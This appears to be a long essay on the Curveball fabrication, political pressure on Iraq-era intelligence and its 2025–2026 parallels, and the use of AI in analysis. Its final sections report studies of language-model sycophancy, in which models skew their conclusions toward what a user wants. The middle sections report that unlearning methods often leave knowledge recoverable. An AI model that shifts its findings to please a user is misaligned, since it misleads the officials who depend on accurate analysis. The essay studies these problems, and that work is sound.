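Curveball's case took longer to resolve. In April 2003, officials showed him photographs of the trailers that coalition troops had captured, and he identified components similar to those he had described. His identification did not test his account, because a fabricator would also welcome the chance to confirm his story. In May, the CIA and DIA published a paper identifying the trailers as mobile weapons plants. Prados recounts that the State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days.

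That summer, WINPAC analysts went to Iraq and interviewed the people Curveball had named as designers of the program. None of them knew who he was. By the end of October, the analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". But CIA managers and some other analysts continued to defend it. In late November, Tenet personally asked the Germans for access to Curveball. The head of the German service agreed in December, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign.

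Most analysts stopped believing Curveball in January 2004, when the CIA obtained travel records that contradicted his story of the accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March, and he could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf. The agencies recalled 95 reports distributed by Defense HUMINT and six distributed by the CIA. The CIA told senior policymakers about the recall, but by March 2005 WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological program.

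The CIA's inspector general gave three reasons for the delay. Managers wanted the Survey Group to finish its work first, the agency was trying to reach Curveball, and WINPAC's analysts disagreed sharply among themselves. These were fair reasons to delay a final verdict in autumn 2003, but not to leave readers unaware that the main source was in serious doubt. The attempt to reach him also could not explain the delay after March 2004.

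Managers also punished analysts who wanted a faster correction. In late 2003, an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq argued that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased", and he later had to leave WINPAC. A chemical weapons analyst who pressed for a reassessment also had to leave. The commission attributed this to bad management. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) thought most reasonable observers would conclude that managers were protecting an assessment the White House had relied on. In either case, the remaining analysts would have learned to keep quiet.

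WINPAC may not have been unusual. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of its analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate. WINPAC's figure would not have included analysts who had already left, but the survey gives little reason to think that replacing one center would solve the problem.

### Tracing a judgment back to its sources

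Software could have connected the two facts that most CIA officials knew only separately. If every finished paper included a record of its sources, then when someone raised a new doubt about a source, the software could find each judgment that used his reporting and show how heavily it depended on him.

Jon Doyle described an AI program of this kind in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). It stores the reasons for each belief. When someone withdraws a reason, the program finds the beliefs that depended on that reason and drops those that have no other support. The method works when people or programs have recorded the reasons accurately, which is difficult for judgments written in prose. A language model could help by linking each sentence of a draft to the reports behind it, though someone would have to check the links.

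Limiting alerts to doubted sources that important judgments depend on would also keep their number manageable. Suppose an agency has 1,000 sources, and officers have recorded doubts about 10 percent of them. Alerts for all of these sources would produce 100 alerts, and analysts would soon ignore them. But if only 20 of the 1,000 sources each provide most of the evidence for an important judgment, and doubts are equally common among them, only two would meet both conditions. Curveball would have met both in 2002.

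Scientists already use a simple version of this in the reference manager Zotero, which since 2019 has compared users' libraries with a database of retracted papers and warned them when they try to cite one. Such warnings are needed because people rarely notice retractions on their own. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 citations of biomedical papers made after the papers had been retracted, and found that only about 5 percent acknowledged the retraction.

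By 2005, intelligence agencies had begun to link reports to later warnings about them. Defense HUMINT had started attaching fabrication notices electronically to the reports they concerned, and the CIA's director was working on rules to link reports with later recalls and corrections across the agencies. The public does not know how well these links work today. The AI coworkers that the CIA plans for its analysts could check whether a report has been recalled or corrected.

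In the Iraq case, the check would have worked best on the known fabricator, because a formal warning about him already existed. Matching report numbers would not have been enough to catch the *Vanity Fair* citation, but a language model might have detected that the magazine's defector and the DIA's source told the same story. For Curveball, someone would first have had to record the German's warning. Officers would be more likely to do that if the system let them record an unproven doubt without declaring the source a fabricator. The system could also show analysts that a serious doubt existed while hiding details that would identify who raised it.

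### What a recall does not reach

An AI system can retain a claim after the report behind it has been recalled. If the agency keeps its reports in a database that the model searches for each question, staff can delete the report so that the model no longer finds it. But earlier summaries may still contain the claim, and so may the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks, especially if it wrote down "Iraq has mobile plants" without the source. The continuous system that *Emergent Intelligence* proposes could deliver a recall within minutes, but by then it would also have passed the original claim to more places.

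The claim is harder to remove once a model has been trained on the reports, because staff cannot delete it from a single place. Models also do not reliably connect a claim they have learned with its later withdrawal. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 retracted or seriously questioned scientific articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When asked whether claims from retracted articles were true, the model gave a positive answer about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small, now old model, and a system that looked up retractions before answering should do better.

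"Unlearning" methods adjust a trained model so that it stops producing particular information, but they often hide the information instead of removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) applied several of these methods and then retrained the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models' accuracy on other forgotten facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones in the retraining, returned to 88 percent of its original level.

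Routine changes to an AI model can restore claims from withdrawn intelligence reports that an agency had tried to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined compression, which developers use to run models on cheaper hardware. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their general abilities, models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After strong compression, they retained 83 percent. An agency could therefore test a model, find that it no longer repeats Curveball's claims, and see them return after a technical update. The experiments used models and methods from 2024, so newer methods may be more reliable. It is safer not to train models on raw intelligence reports.

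People have trouble forgetting too. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read that a closet in a burning warehouse had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, although they remembered the correction. Some WINPAC analysts likewise had years of conclusions that depended on Curveball. After a recall, an agency could have a model that was not trained on the recalled reports analyze the remaining evidence from scratch.

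### Who would object?

Henoch could argue against using Curveball because she had a different job and different information from the analyst. If one AI system had read the operational messages, summarized the reports and drafted the judgment, the disagreement might never have reached a meeting. An agency could preserve this kind of disagreement by giving a second system only the information about the source and asking it to argue against using him. But an official would still have to decide between the two systems' arguments.

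That official might well defer to the system that had read all the reports, as McLaughlin's assistant deferred to the analyst. Experiments show that experts can give up correct judgments when a machine disagrees. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

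Language models can have a similar effect. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of those working without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using it. The correct answer depended on noticing that interview notes changed the meaning of figures in a spreadsheet. Intelligence analysts face the same kind of task when a remark about a source changes the value of his reports.

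These studies do not show that officials would trust a machine more than they trusted WINPAC's analyst. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Still, the finding suggests that replacing the analyst with a model would not by itself make deference worse. The greater danger may be that one model would advise many officials, leaving no one who had formed a view without it.

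Agencies can make people think before they defer to an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, request it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system showed its recommendation with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, so staff in a busy office would be tempted to turn them off.

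An AI model has no career to lose by raising an objection, but managers can change its instructions or stop using it, and fewer people would notice than when an analyst is forced out of WINPAC. An agency could guard against this by keeping every objection in a log that the managers responsible for the judgment cannot edit, and by requiring a named official to accept or reject each one in writing. Such a log would have shown what McLaughlin received in January 2003. It might not have included the German's warning, because he apparently spoke frankly on the understanding that his service could deny it.

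## How far policymakers' pressure shaped the assessments

The Senate Intelligence Committee and the WMD Commission both asked analysts whether political pressure had made them change a judgment about Iraq's weapons. None said it had, and both inquiries reported no evidence of politicization. Their critics reply that policymakers can distort intelligence without ordering anyone to change a judgment. The critics are right about that, but pressure does not explain why the agencies first believed Iraq had the weapons. It more plausibly made them too confident in 2002 and slow to reconsider afterwards.

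### Four channels

Politicization means bending intelligence judgments toward what policymakers prefer, whether on orders or in anticipation of their wishes. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, distinguishes four forms in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). The table gives an example of each from outside the Iraq case.

| Channel | How it works | Example |
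|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | Someone demands a different conclusion, or appoints people who will deliver it | In 1967 General William Westmoreland lowered estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over a CIA analyst's objections |
| Loaded or repeated questions | Officials show by what they ask, and how often, which answer they want | In the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for harsher estimates of the Soviet arsenal |
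| Selective use | Officials publish or pass on the intelligence that suits them and leave out the rest | In July 2026 the White House released raw reports to support a claim about Chinese election interference that the agencies' joint assessment had rejected |
| Retaliation | Officials punish people for unwelcome conclusions, which warns everyone else | In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the security clearances of dozens of current and former officers |

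The WMD Commission mainly asked whether analysts had changed a judgment because someone pushed them toward a particular conclusion. In *Case Study* it also considered a broader definition of politicization from the CIA's ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about bias. His definition covers any skewing of judgments, even unintentional, to support or oppose a policy. The commission said it found no politicization under this definition either.

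Neither definition covers policymakers' selective use of assessments, because an official can quote half of an assessment without altering the text. The commission had no authority to examine such selective use.

### What the analysts told the inquiries

Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, appealed at least nine times in mid-2003 for people to come forward if they had felt pressure. His staff also questioned analysts about it in interviews and contacted five people who seemed likely to have evidence of it. One of the five had run an office in INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, and had publicly accused the administration of a "faith-based intelligence attitude". He told the staff that the department's leaders had not pressured him on Iraq. He had retired before the agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate.

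The commission heard similar testimony. The officers who ran the estimate said that policymakers had pressed them only about the three-week deadline. But two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center alleged that one of those officers had deliberately left out their lower figure for Iraq's chemical stockpile. The commission rejected the allegation. The center had suggested only slightly softer wording, and it never registered a dissent despite having several chances to do so through the DIA.

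Paul Pillar doubted that interviews could settle whether pressure from policymakers had shaped the assessments. As the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, he was responsible for joint assessments of the region. In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, he argued that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest attempts. Analysts who had given in would also be unlikely to admit it, since giving in is more damning than making an ordinary mistake.

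An analyst's denial of having yielded to pressure can be weak evidence. If an investigator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an analyst yielded, and that nine in ten analysts who yielded would deny it or not realize it, a denial lowers the probability only to 28 percent. Dozens of denials are stronger evidence than one, but they add less if all the analysts have the same reason to deny it.

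The commission also had an April 2004 survey in which 7 percent of analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, said they had experienced or seen a judgment there change to suit a customer's preference. The commission put this figure in an endnote and did not reconcile it with its finding. The survey question, as quoted, did not mention Iraq, and a customer's preference need not be political, but the answers were still a reason to investigate further.

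The commission also cited a November 2003 inquiry by the CIA's ombudsman, which found that political pressure had not changed any analyst's judgment. That inquiry was about the CIA's apparent delay in reassessing Iraq's weapons after the war, so it is weak evidence about pressure in 2002. A former WINPAC analyst told the commission that managers were slow to give up Curveball's reporting because they worried how it would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the CIA's leaders work, and to "downtown", apparently meaning the White House. If he was right, managers were anticipating what policymakers wanted, which comes close to the ombudsman's definition of politicization. The commission classified the managers' slowness as reluctance to admit error.

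### Questions that suggested an answer

The best-known allegation of pressure concerned Vice President Cheney's visits to the CIA. He made about five to eight between September 2001 and February 2003. Analysts who met him told the Senate committee that he listened to their briefings and asked questions. A senior WINPAC manager said there was "no question they had a point of view" but that nobody pushed the analysts toward it. The committee concluded that the visits were not attempts at pressure and that those who took part did not see them that way.

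Repeated questioning is harder to dismiss as a form of pressure. The head of the CIA's analytic directorate told the committee that policymakers kept returning to certain points, and that an analyst might see this as reluctance to accept an answer. She said her examples concerned terrorism, not Iraq's weapons. Richard Kerr, a retired CIA official who led an internal review of the Iraq intelligence, said there had been many questions on both subjects, some repetitive. People had complained informally to his team that the questioning amounted to pressure. His team would not name them, and he could not say whether any worked on weapons. He found the questioning normal and believed nobody had changed a judgment because of it.

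The commission defended policymakers' right to ask hard questions, even when they ask because they dislike an answer. This is sensible, since tougher questions about Curveball would have helped a great deal. But questioning becomes a problem when officials question only the answers they dislike. Suppose they send back every unwelcome assessment and accept every welcome one, and each new version has a 10 percent chance of giving the answer they want. After five rounds, they have a 41 percent chance of getting that answer, even if no analyst ever feels threatened.

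On Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, the CIA partly gave officials what they wanted. In June 2002 its counterterrorism analysts published a paper that described its approach as "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections. The agency's regional analysts complained that the paper went further than they would have and that nobody had cleared it with them. The ombudsman investigated and blamed a strained relationship between the two offices. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain why the paper leaned toward finding connections.

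The commission conceded that the atmosphere had influenced analysts. It wrote that some sensed that challenges to the conventional wisdom about Iraq's weapons would be unwelcome, and that the approach of war helped make them more willing to accept dubious information. WINPAC analysts said that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. A senior DIA analyst told the Senate committee that people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would not welcome, but he could not name an Iraq assessment that had changed as a result.

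The commission heard from the national intelligence officer for the Near East, which was Pillar's post. He described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly expected war, but said that it had not dictated their view of the weapons and that he did not see how they could have reached a different one from the intelligence they had. In his 2006 article, Pillar gave the atmosphere more weight, comparing it to a strong wind that always blew in one direction and that analysts naturally bent with, perhaps without noticing. The two accounts are compatible if the atmosphere affected how firmly analysts stated their view more than the view itself.

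### Claims that went beyond the intelligence

Pillar mainly accused the administration of using intelligence to justify a war it had already decided on. He wrote that the agencies' mistakes about weapons did not lead to the war, and that policymakers did not ask him for any assessment of Iraq until a year after the invasion.

The most systematic evidence on how officials used intelligence is in a 2008 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*. Democrats controlled the committee by then. The table shows the report's main findings.

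| Officials' statements about | How they compared with the intelligence |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Generally supported, but left out the disagreements between agencies |
| Biological weapons | Supported |
| Chemical weapons | Supported, but left out the uncertainty about current production |
| A partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda | Not supported |
| Saddam's readiness to give such weapons to terrorists | Contradicted |

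Jay Rockefeller, the committee's chairman, described these results more harshly than the table suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, he said the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". That is fair for the claims about al-Qaeda, but on weapons, officials had mostly repeated what the agencies told them and left out the doubts.

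Two Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the report, and the other five Republicans voted against it. The dissenters objected that the staff had picked which statements to examine, had not interviewed the officials who made them, and had ignored similar statements by Democrats who had seen the same intelligence. Rockefeller himself had said in October 2002 that Iraq was working aggressively on nuclear weapons. The Democrats' statements are a good argument against the idea that only the White House exaggerated, but they do not excuse the claims about al-Qaeda, which the agencies' own assessments did not support.

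Officials in the Pentagon's policy office went further and wrote their own assessment of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. In 2002 they presented it to senior officials, including some at the White House. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in February 2007 that the briefings were inappropriate, though not illegal, because they did not make clear how far they departed from the intelligence agencies' consensus. Douglas Feith, who had run the policy office, replied that his staff had been criticizing weak intelligence work and that policymakers should do so.

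Critics, including Curlee, usually attribute this kind of activity to the Office of Special Plans, one part of Feith's organization. The inspector general found that the office of that name had not carried out the activities he reviewed. A second Senate report also examined Feith's organization, but it dealt mainly with secret meetings between Pentagon staff and Iranians. Rockefeller (2008) presented it in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* on the same day as the report on public statements. The briefings on al-Qaeda show that officials bypassed the agencies, but they cannot explain why the agencies themselves were wrong about weapons.

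### When leaders have already committed themselves

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that politicization begins when a leader publicly commits to a controversial policy and faces opposition from people whose support he needs, such as legislators or members of his own party. Intelligence can help win them over, because the public assumes that the agencies have secret knowledge and no political agenda. For the same reason, open disagreement from the agencies would be very damaging. The leader therefore oversells the intelligence and presses the agencies to agree. A leader who has made no such commitment can ignore intelligence he dislikes.

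The model fits the late summer of 2002 well. Paul Kerr of *Arms Control Today* pointed out that Cheney declared, before the estimate was finished, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wrote in his memoir that Cheney's speech of August 26 went well beyond what the agency's analysis could support. He regretted not telling Cheney so privately, because his silence implied agreement. By the time the agencies met to write the estimate, they could not reach a different conclusion without contradicting the vice president in the middle of a debate about war.

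In 2004 three Democrats on the Senate committee, Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, attached a statement to its report arguing that officials' public claims had put pressure on analysts. Rockefeller complained of a "cascade of ominous statements" and said the report defined pressure too narrowly, according to PBS (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the committee was divided on this issue but unanimous about the agencies' mistakes.

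Roberts answered that the committee had found "quite the opposite" of political influence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed and blamed decades of neglect. It also criticized the committee for not examining why its own members had failed to scrutinize the evidence before the war. Neglect explains why the agencies had so few sources in Iraq, but not why they wrote about those sources with more confidence in October 2002 than two years earlier.

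The dates of the judgments help to separate pressure from other causes. If officials' pressure for war produced a judgment, that judgment should have become firmer after the pressure began.

| Judgment | When it hardened | What pressure could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | From 2000, when Curveball's reports began to arrive | Not the start, because Bill Clinton was still president; possibly the missing caveats of October 2002 |
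| Nuclear program | From 2001, after Iraq tried to buy the aluminum tubes | Little of the CIA's first view, which it formed before September 11; possibly its refusal to reconsider |
| Chemical weapons | During 2002 | Possibly part of the change, though analysts based it on satellite images of trucks |
| Cooperation with al-Qaeda | The agencies never reached the judgment officials wanted | The aggressive paper of June 2002 |

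The last row is the strongest evidence against blaming the failure simply on politicization, as Robert Jervis has argued. Officials pressed the agencies hardest about al-Qaeda, and there the agencies mostly resisted. A senior DIA analyst told the Senate committee that the agency's terrorism analysts knew Pentagon officials wanted firmer links between Iraq and al-Qaeda but did not change their assessment. If pressure had been the main cause of the agencies' errors, the worst errors should have been about terrorism, but they were about weapons, where the agencies already agreed with the White House.

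However, the comparison does not rule out that pressure affected the weapons judgments. Analysts who already believe something need little encouragement to state it more firmly, and they may not notice the encouragement. Pressure may also help explain why the agencies did not reopen the question when UN inspectors found no active programs. It may help explain why the Energy Department was reluctant to contradict the nuclear judgment before the war, though the department's analyst denied that anyone had pressured it. Pressure is a better explanation for that reluctance than for the original mistake.

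There is little evidence that policymakers punished analysts over Iraq's weapons before the war. The clearest attempt at retaliation in the Senate report concerned Cuba. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau objected to wording about Cuban biological weapons in a speech by John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control. Bolton berated him and months later asked the analyst's new office director to take him off his subject. The bureau refused. The analyst said his career did not suffer, though his supervisors told him to limit contact with Bolton's office.

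After the invasion, officials told journalists that the wife of Joseph Wilson, who had publicly challenged the claim about uranium from Niger, worked for the CIA. Cheney's chief of staff was later convicted of lying to investigators, but prosecutors charged nobody with the leak. The leak came too late to influence the estimate, though it could have discouraged others from speaking up.

### The British findings

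Lord Butler's committee found no evidence that anyone had pulled the Joint Intelligence Committee's (JIC) assessments toward the government's policy or deliberately distorted them. But it thought that producing a public dossier had strained the JIC's normal standards of neutrality. It recommended that the JIC's chairman be someone demonstrably beyond influence, probably in his last job before retirement, since an official who expects no further promotion has less reason to please a prime minister.

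In January 2004, after an inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, the judge Lord Hutton cleared the government of inserting claims it knew to be false into the dossier. But he added that Tony Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have subconsciously influenced members of the intelligence committee to choose firmer wording. Interviews would be unlikely to detect this kind of influence, because the people affected are unaware of it.

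Sir John Chilcot's inquiry also found in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that Blair had presented the judgments with unjustified certainty, and that the intelligence committee should have told him that its information did not establish continued production beyond doubt. Neither the committee nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. Blair and his intelligence advisers agreed, so neither had to press the other.

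Many critics cite the Downing Street memo as proof that officials altered intelligence to justify war. The memo is the minutes of a meeting Blair held on July 23, 2002, and the *Sunday Times* published it in May 2005. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, had just returned from Washington and reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". According to Tenet's memoir, Dearlove later explained that he had meant the undisciplined way people around Cheney used intelligence, not that anyone had altered it.

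Both men had reputations to protect by then. But the participants probably did not think the weapons were an invention, because the minutes show them discussing what to do if Saddam used them on the first day of a war. The memo is good evidence that Washington was choosing intelligence to suit a decision, but it does not show that officials told analysts what to write.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

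In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to enter the United States. A finding that it had would have supported the administration's use of a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans. The council concluded that the government had not directed the gang. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the conclusion, and that Gabbard dismissed the chair when he refused.

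Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA into her own headquarters. Betts recounts in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that her spokesperson said the aim was to end "the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Senior officials have defended the wider removals as a way to purge abuses from Democratic administrations, according to RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence*. Asking the council to look again was legitimate by the WMD Commission's standard. Dismissing its chair after he stood by the answer is much harder to defend, unless the administration can identify a fault in the analysis. If Curlee's account is right, the dismissal was a more direct use of power against analysts than anything either American inquiry found in the Iraq case.

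Curlee has a personal stake in the dispute, since she says the administration fired her from the National Security Council staff for being transgender. CIA director John Ratcliffe reviewed the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump, and found that they had worked too fast, restricted information too tightly, and included a dossier of unverified allegations over senior analysts' objections. Despite her stake, Curlee agrees that these were real problems. She objects to the criminal referral and public denunciations that followed, and points out that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed the assessment.

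In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 finished reports. According to a CIA (2026) press release, the reports fell short of the agency's analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds produced over the previous decade, and an internal review under deputy director Michael Ellis agreed. The agency published redacted versions of three of the reports, which covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic.

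Curlee calls this an attack on "woke" topics and says Ratcliffe offered no evidence that the reports lacked objectivity. Agencies should withdraw bad analysis, and in 2003 and 2004 the CIA did so far too slowly. But Curveball's reports were recalled because he had lied, whereas the 2026 press release identifies no factual errors and does not specify which standard each report failed. Curlee proposes that Congress require agencies to give a written reason for every such retraction and to preserve any dissents. Outsiders could then distinguish a correction from a purge, at least if the oversight committees could compare the reports.

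*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, Reuters, November 3, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts now avoid writing anything at odds with the White House's views, but did not say on which subjects. If they are right, some analysts are censoring themselves, which a later inquiry would struggle to detect.

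The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in the council's assessments, and an official in the Director of National Intelligence's office said output remained close to its historical level. The White House did not respond to Reuters. Jay Clayton, who took over as Director of National Intelligence in August, has resumed the briefings to Congress on election threats that Gabbard's office stopped in 2025.

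Much of the breakdown may also come from a fight between agencies over control. The CIA accused a task force set up by Gabbard of bypassing the normal rules on sharing and declassifying intelligence, while her office accused the CIA of blocking its access, according to the Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*. Whatever the cause, fewer joint assessments give agencies fewer places to record dissent. In 2002 the State and Energy Departments could put their disagreement about the aluminum tubes in the same document as the CIA's view. A policymaker who receives only the CIA's own paper may never learn that another agency disagrees.

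Betts, a political scientist who has long studied intelligence failures, cautions that each side now accuses the other of politicization. He thinks the Trump administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by intelligence staff. But he expects neither side to accept evidence from the other, so whichever party is out of power may stop believing the agencies. A future administration that replaced the agencies' current leaders could appear to be taking revenge. To avoid this, he suggests promoting career professionals, choosing a director from the other party, or giving directors fixed terms that do not end when the president changes.

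Curlee also wants stronger protection for the intelligence community's ombudsman, who works inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and proposes that the ombudsman report directly to Congress. The CIA's experience after the Iraq war supports this. In November 2003, the analyst who had concluded that Curveball was a fabricator took his concerns to the agency's ombudsman. The ombudsman examined only whether anyone had pressured analysts to change their work, found that nobody had, and referred the matter to the head of analysis, who met WINPAC's analysts and explained why they did not need to publish a reassessment. An ombudsman who reported to Congress might have helped that analyst, but would have done little in October 2002, when the analysts who wrote the estimate believed it and had nothing to report.

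## Whether AI analysts would yield to the same pressure

Paul Pillar thought that analysts in 2002 had yielded to political pressure, perhaps without noticing. Language models have a similar weakness called sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers toward what the user appears to want or believe. A model has no promotion to gain by agreeing, so the tendency most likely comes from its training.

### How training can reward agreement

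Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good responses to instructions. In the last stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they preferred.

Preference training can turn a slight liking for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose that 55 percent of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally accurate one that doesn't. In a common method, a program called a preference model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. Here the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training can then multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by up to e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1,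 the odds can rise 7.4-fold, and a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of that limit. Raters with a slight preference for being corrected would instead produce a less agreeable model. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of evaluation failures, likewise reports that the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparisons used in training.

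*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants then in public use, and found that preference models sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. Later work suggests that human raters are less gullible than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and raters often favored agreement most when the user deserved it.

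OpenAI had a public failure of this kind. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

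Preference training may still not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models were far smaller than the ones agencies would buy, and OpenAI's experience shows that user ratings can make a large model noticeably more sycophantic. But if Yang and colleagues are right, the example answers that developers write or collect matter at least as much as the raters do.

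### What recent tests have found

Most tests of sycophancy measure whether a model will agree with an opinion. An intelligence analyst has to weigh evidence for a reader who hopes for a particular result. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, came closest to testing that situation. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of them affected by a merger, and built in an average price increase of about 4 percent from the merger by the end of the period. They then gave the data to 14 models with a request from a user who wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. They collected 2,160 responses, including those to a second version that relabeled the hospitals as shops.

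The four leading models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, all reported much smaller effects to a user who wanted to find no effect than to a neutral user. The models that were most accurate for a neutral user often changed their answers the most, and newer models tended to change theirs more than older ones.

That trend is alarming, but the experiment probably overstates it. The requests ended with "use the attached dataset to show this effect", which is close to an order, so some of the movement came from following instructions. The researchers also measured movement as a share of each model's neutral estimate. A weak model whose neutral estimate showed almost no effect had little to give up, so it could look steadier than it was. Developers have since replaced all four leading models.

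In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) examined what a model concludes separately from how it sounds. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies, each with four different requests, and ran every combination 30 times. The table lists how often the model's report misjudged what the data showed.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | "Completely honest" | Look for support | Look for faults |
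|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Nothing clear, because the study was too small | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 97 percent is the most worrying figure, because the model abandoned a solid result when it was told to look only for weaknesses, though nobody asked it to say anything false. In the cases behind the 100 percent, the model mostly declined to claim the effect the user hoped for and instead said too confidently that there was none, so that figure does not show flattery. In the second row the model never gave way, presumably because the summary contained a specific reason for doubt that no request could remove. Its tone still changed when the request was to look for faults, and 83 percent of those reports sounded more negative than the data justified.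 Another model did the grading, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

An official could tell a model in one sentence to be "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections, as the CIA's paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda was. These results suggest that the effect would depend heavily on the evidence. A clear, specific flaw in the file is good protection against such pressure, but the model did worst when the evidence was thin, as it was for the agencies on Iraq.

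### Signs of improvement

Some current models keep their answers when a user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral dilemmas. After the model answered, the user said with fair confidence that the opposite was right. The study compared the result with a replay that left out the user's remark, to subtract switches that would have happened anyway. The remark made GPT-5 mini switch sides 38 percentage points more often and Claude Sonnet 5 about 26 points more often, but it had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

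Newer models don't always resist pressure better. Sonnet 4.6 moved by only 3 points, far less than the newer Sonnet 5. But when the user questioned the answer without offering an opinion, Sonnet 4.6 moved by 15 points and Sonnet 5 by 4. An agency that tested only one kind of pressure could easily pick the model that was weakest against the other.

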